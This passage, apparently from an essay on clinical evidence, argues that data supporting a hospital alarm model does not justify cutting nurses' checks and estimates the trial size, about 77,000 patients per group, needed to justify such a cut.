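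The same evidence would not justify cutting the nurses' checks to save money, because that is a different use with a different alternative, and the checks would no longer catch the patients whom the alarm misses. Justifying the cut would take a trial in which some wards reduced their checks. Suppose 2% of patients die in hospital and the managers want an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 2.2%. They would need about 77,000 patients in each group, and more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. This hospital would take over three years to admit that many, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model. The hospital would therefore have to run the trial jointly with others or keep the nurses' checks.
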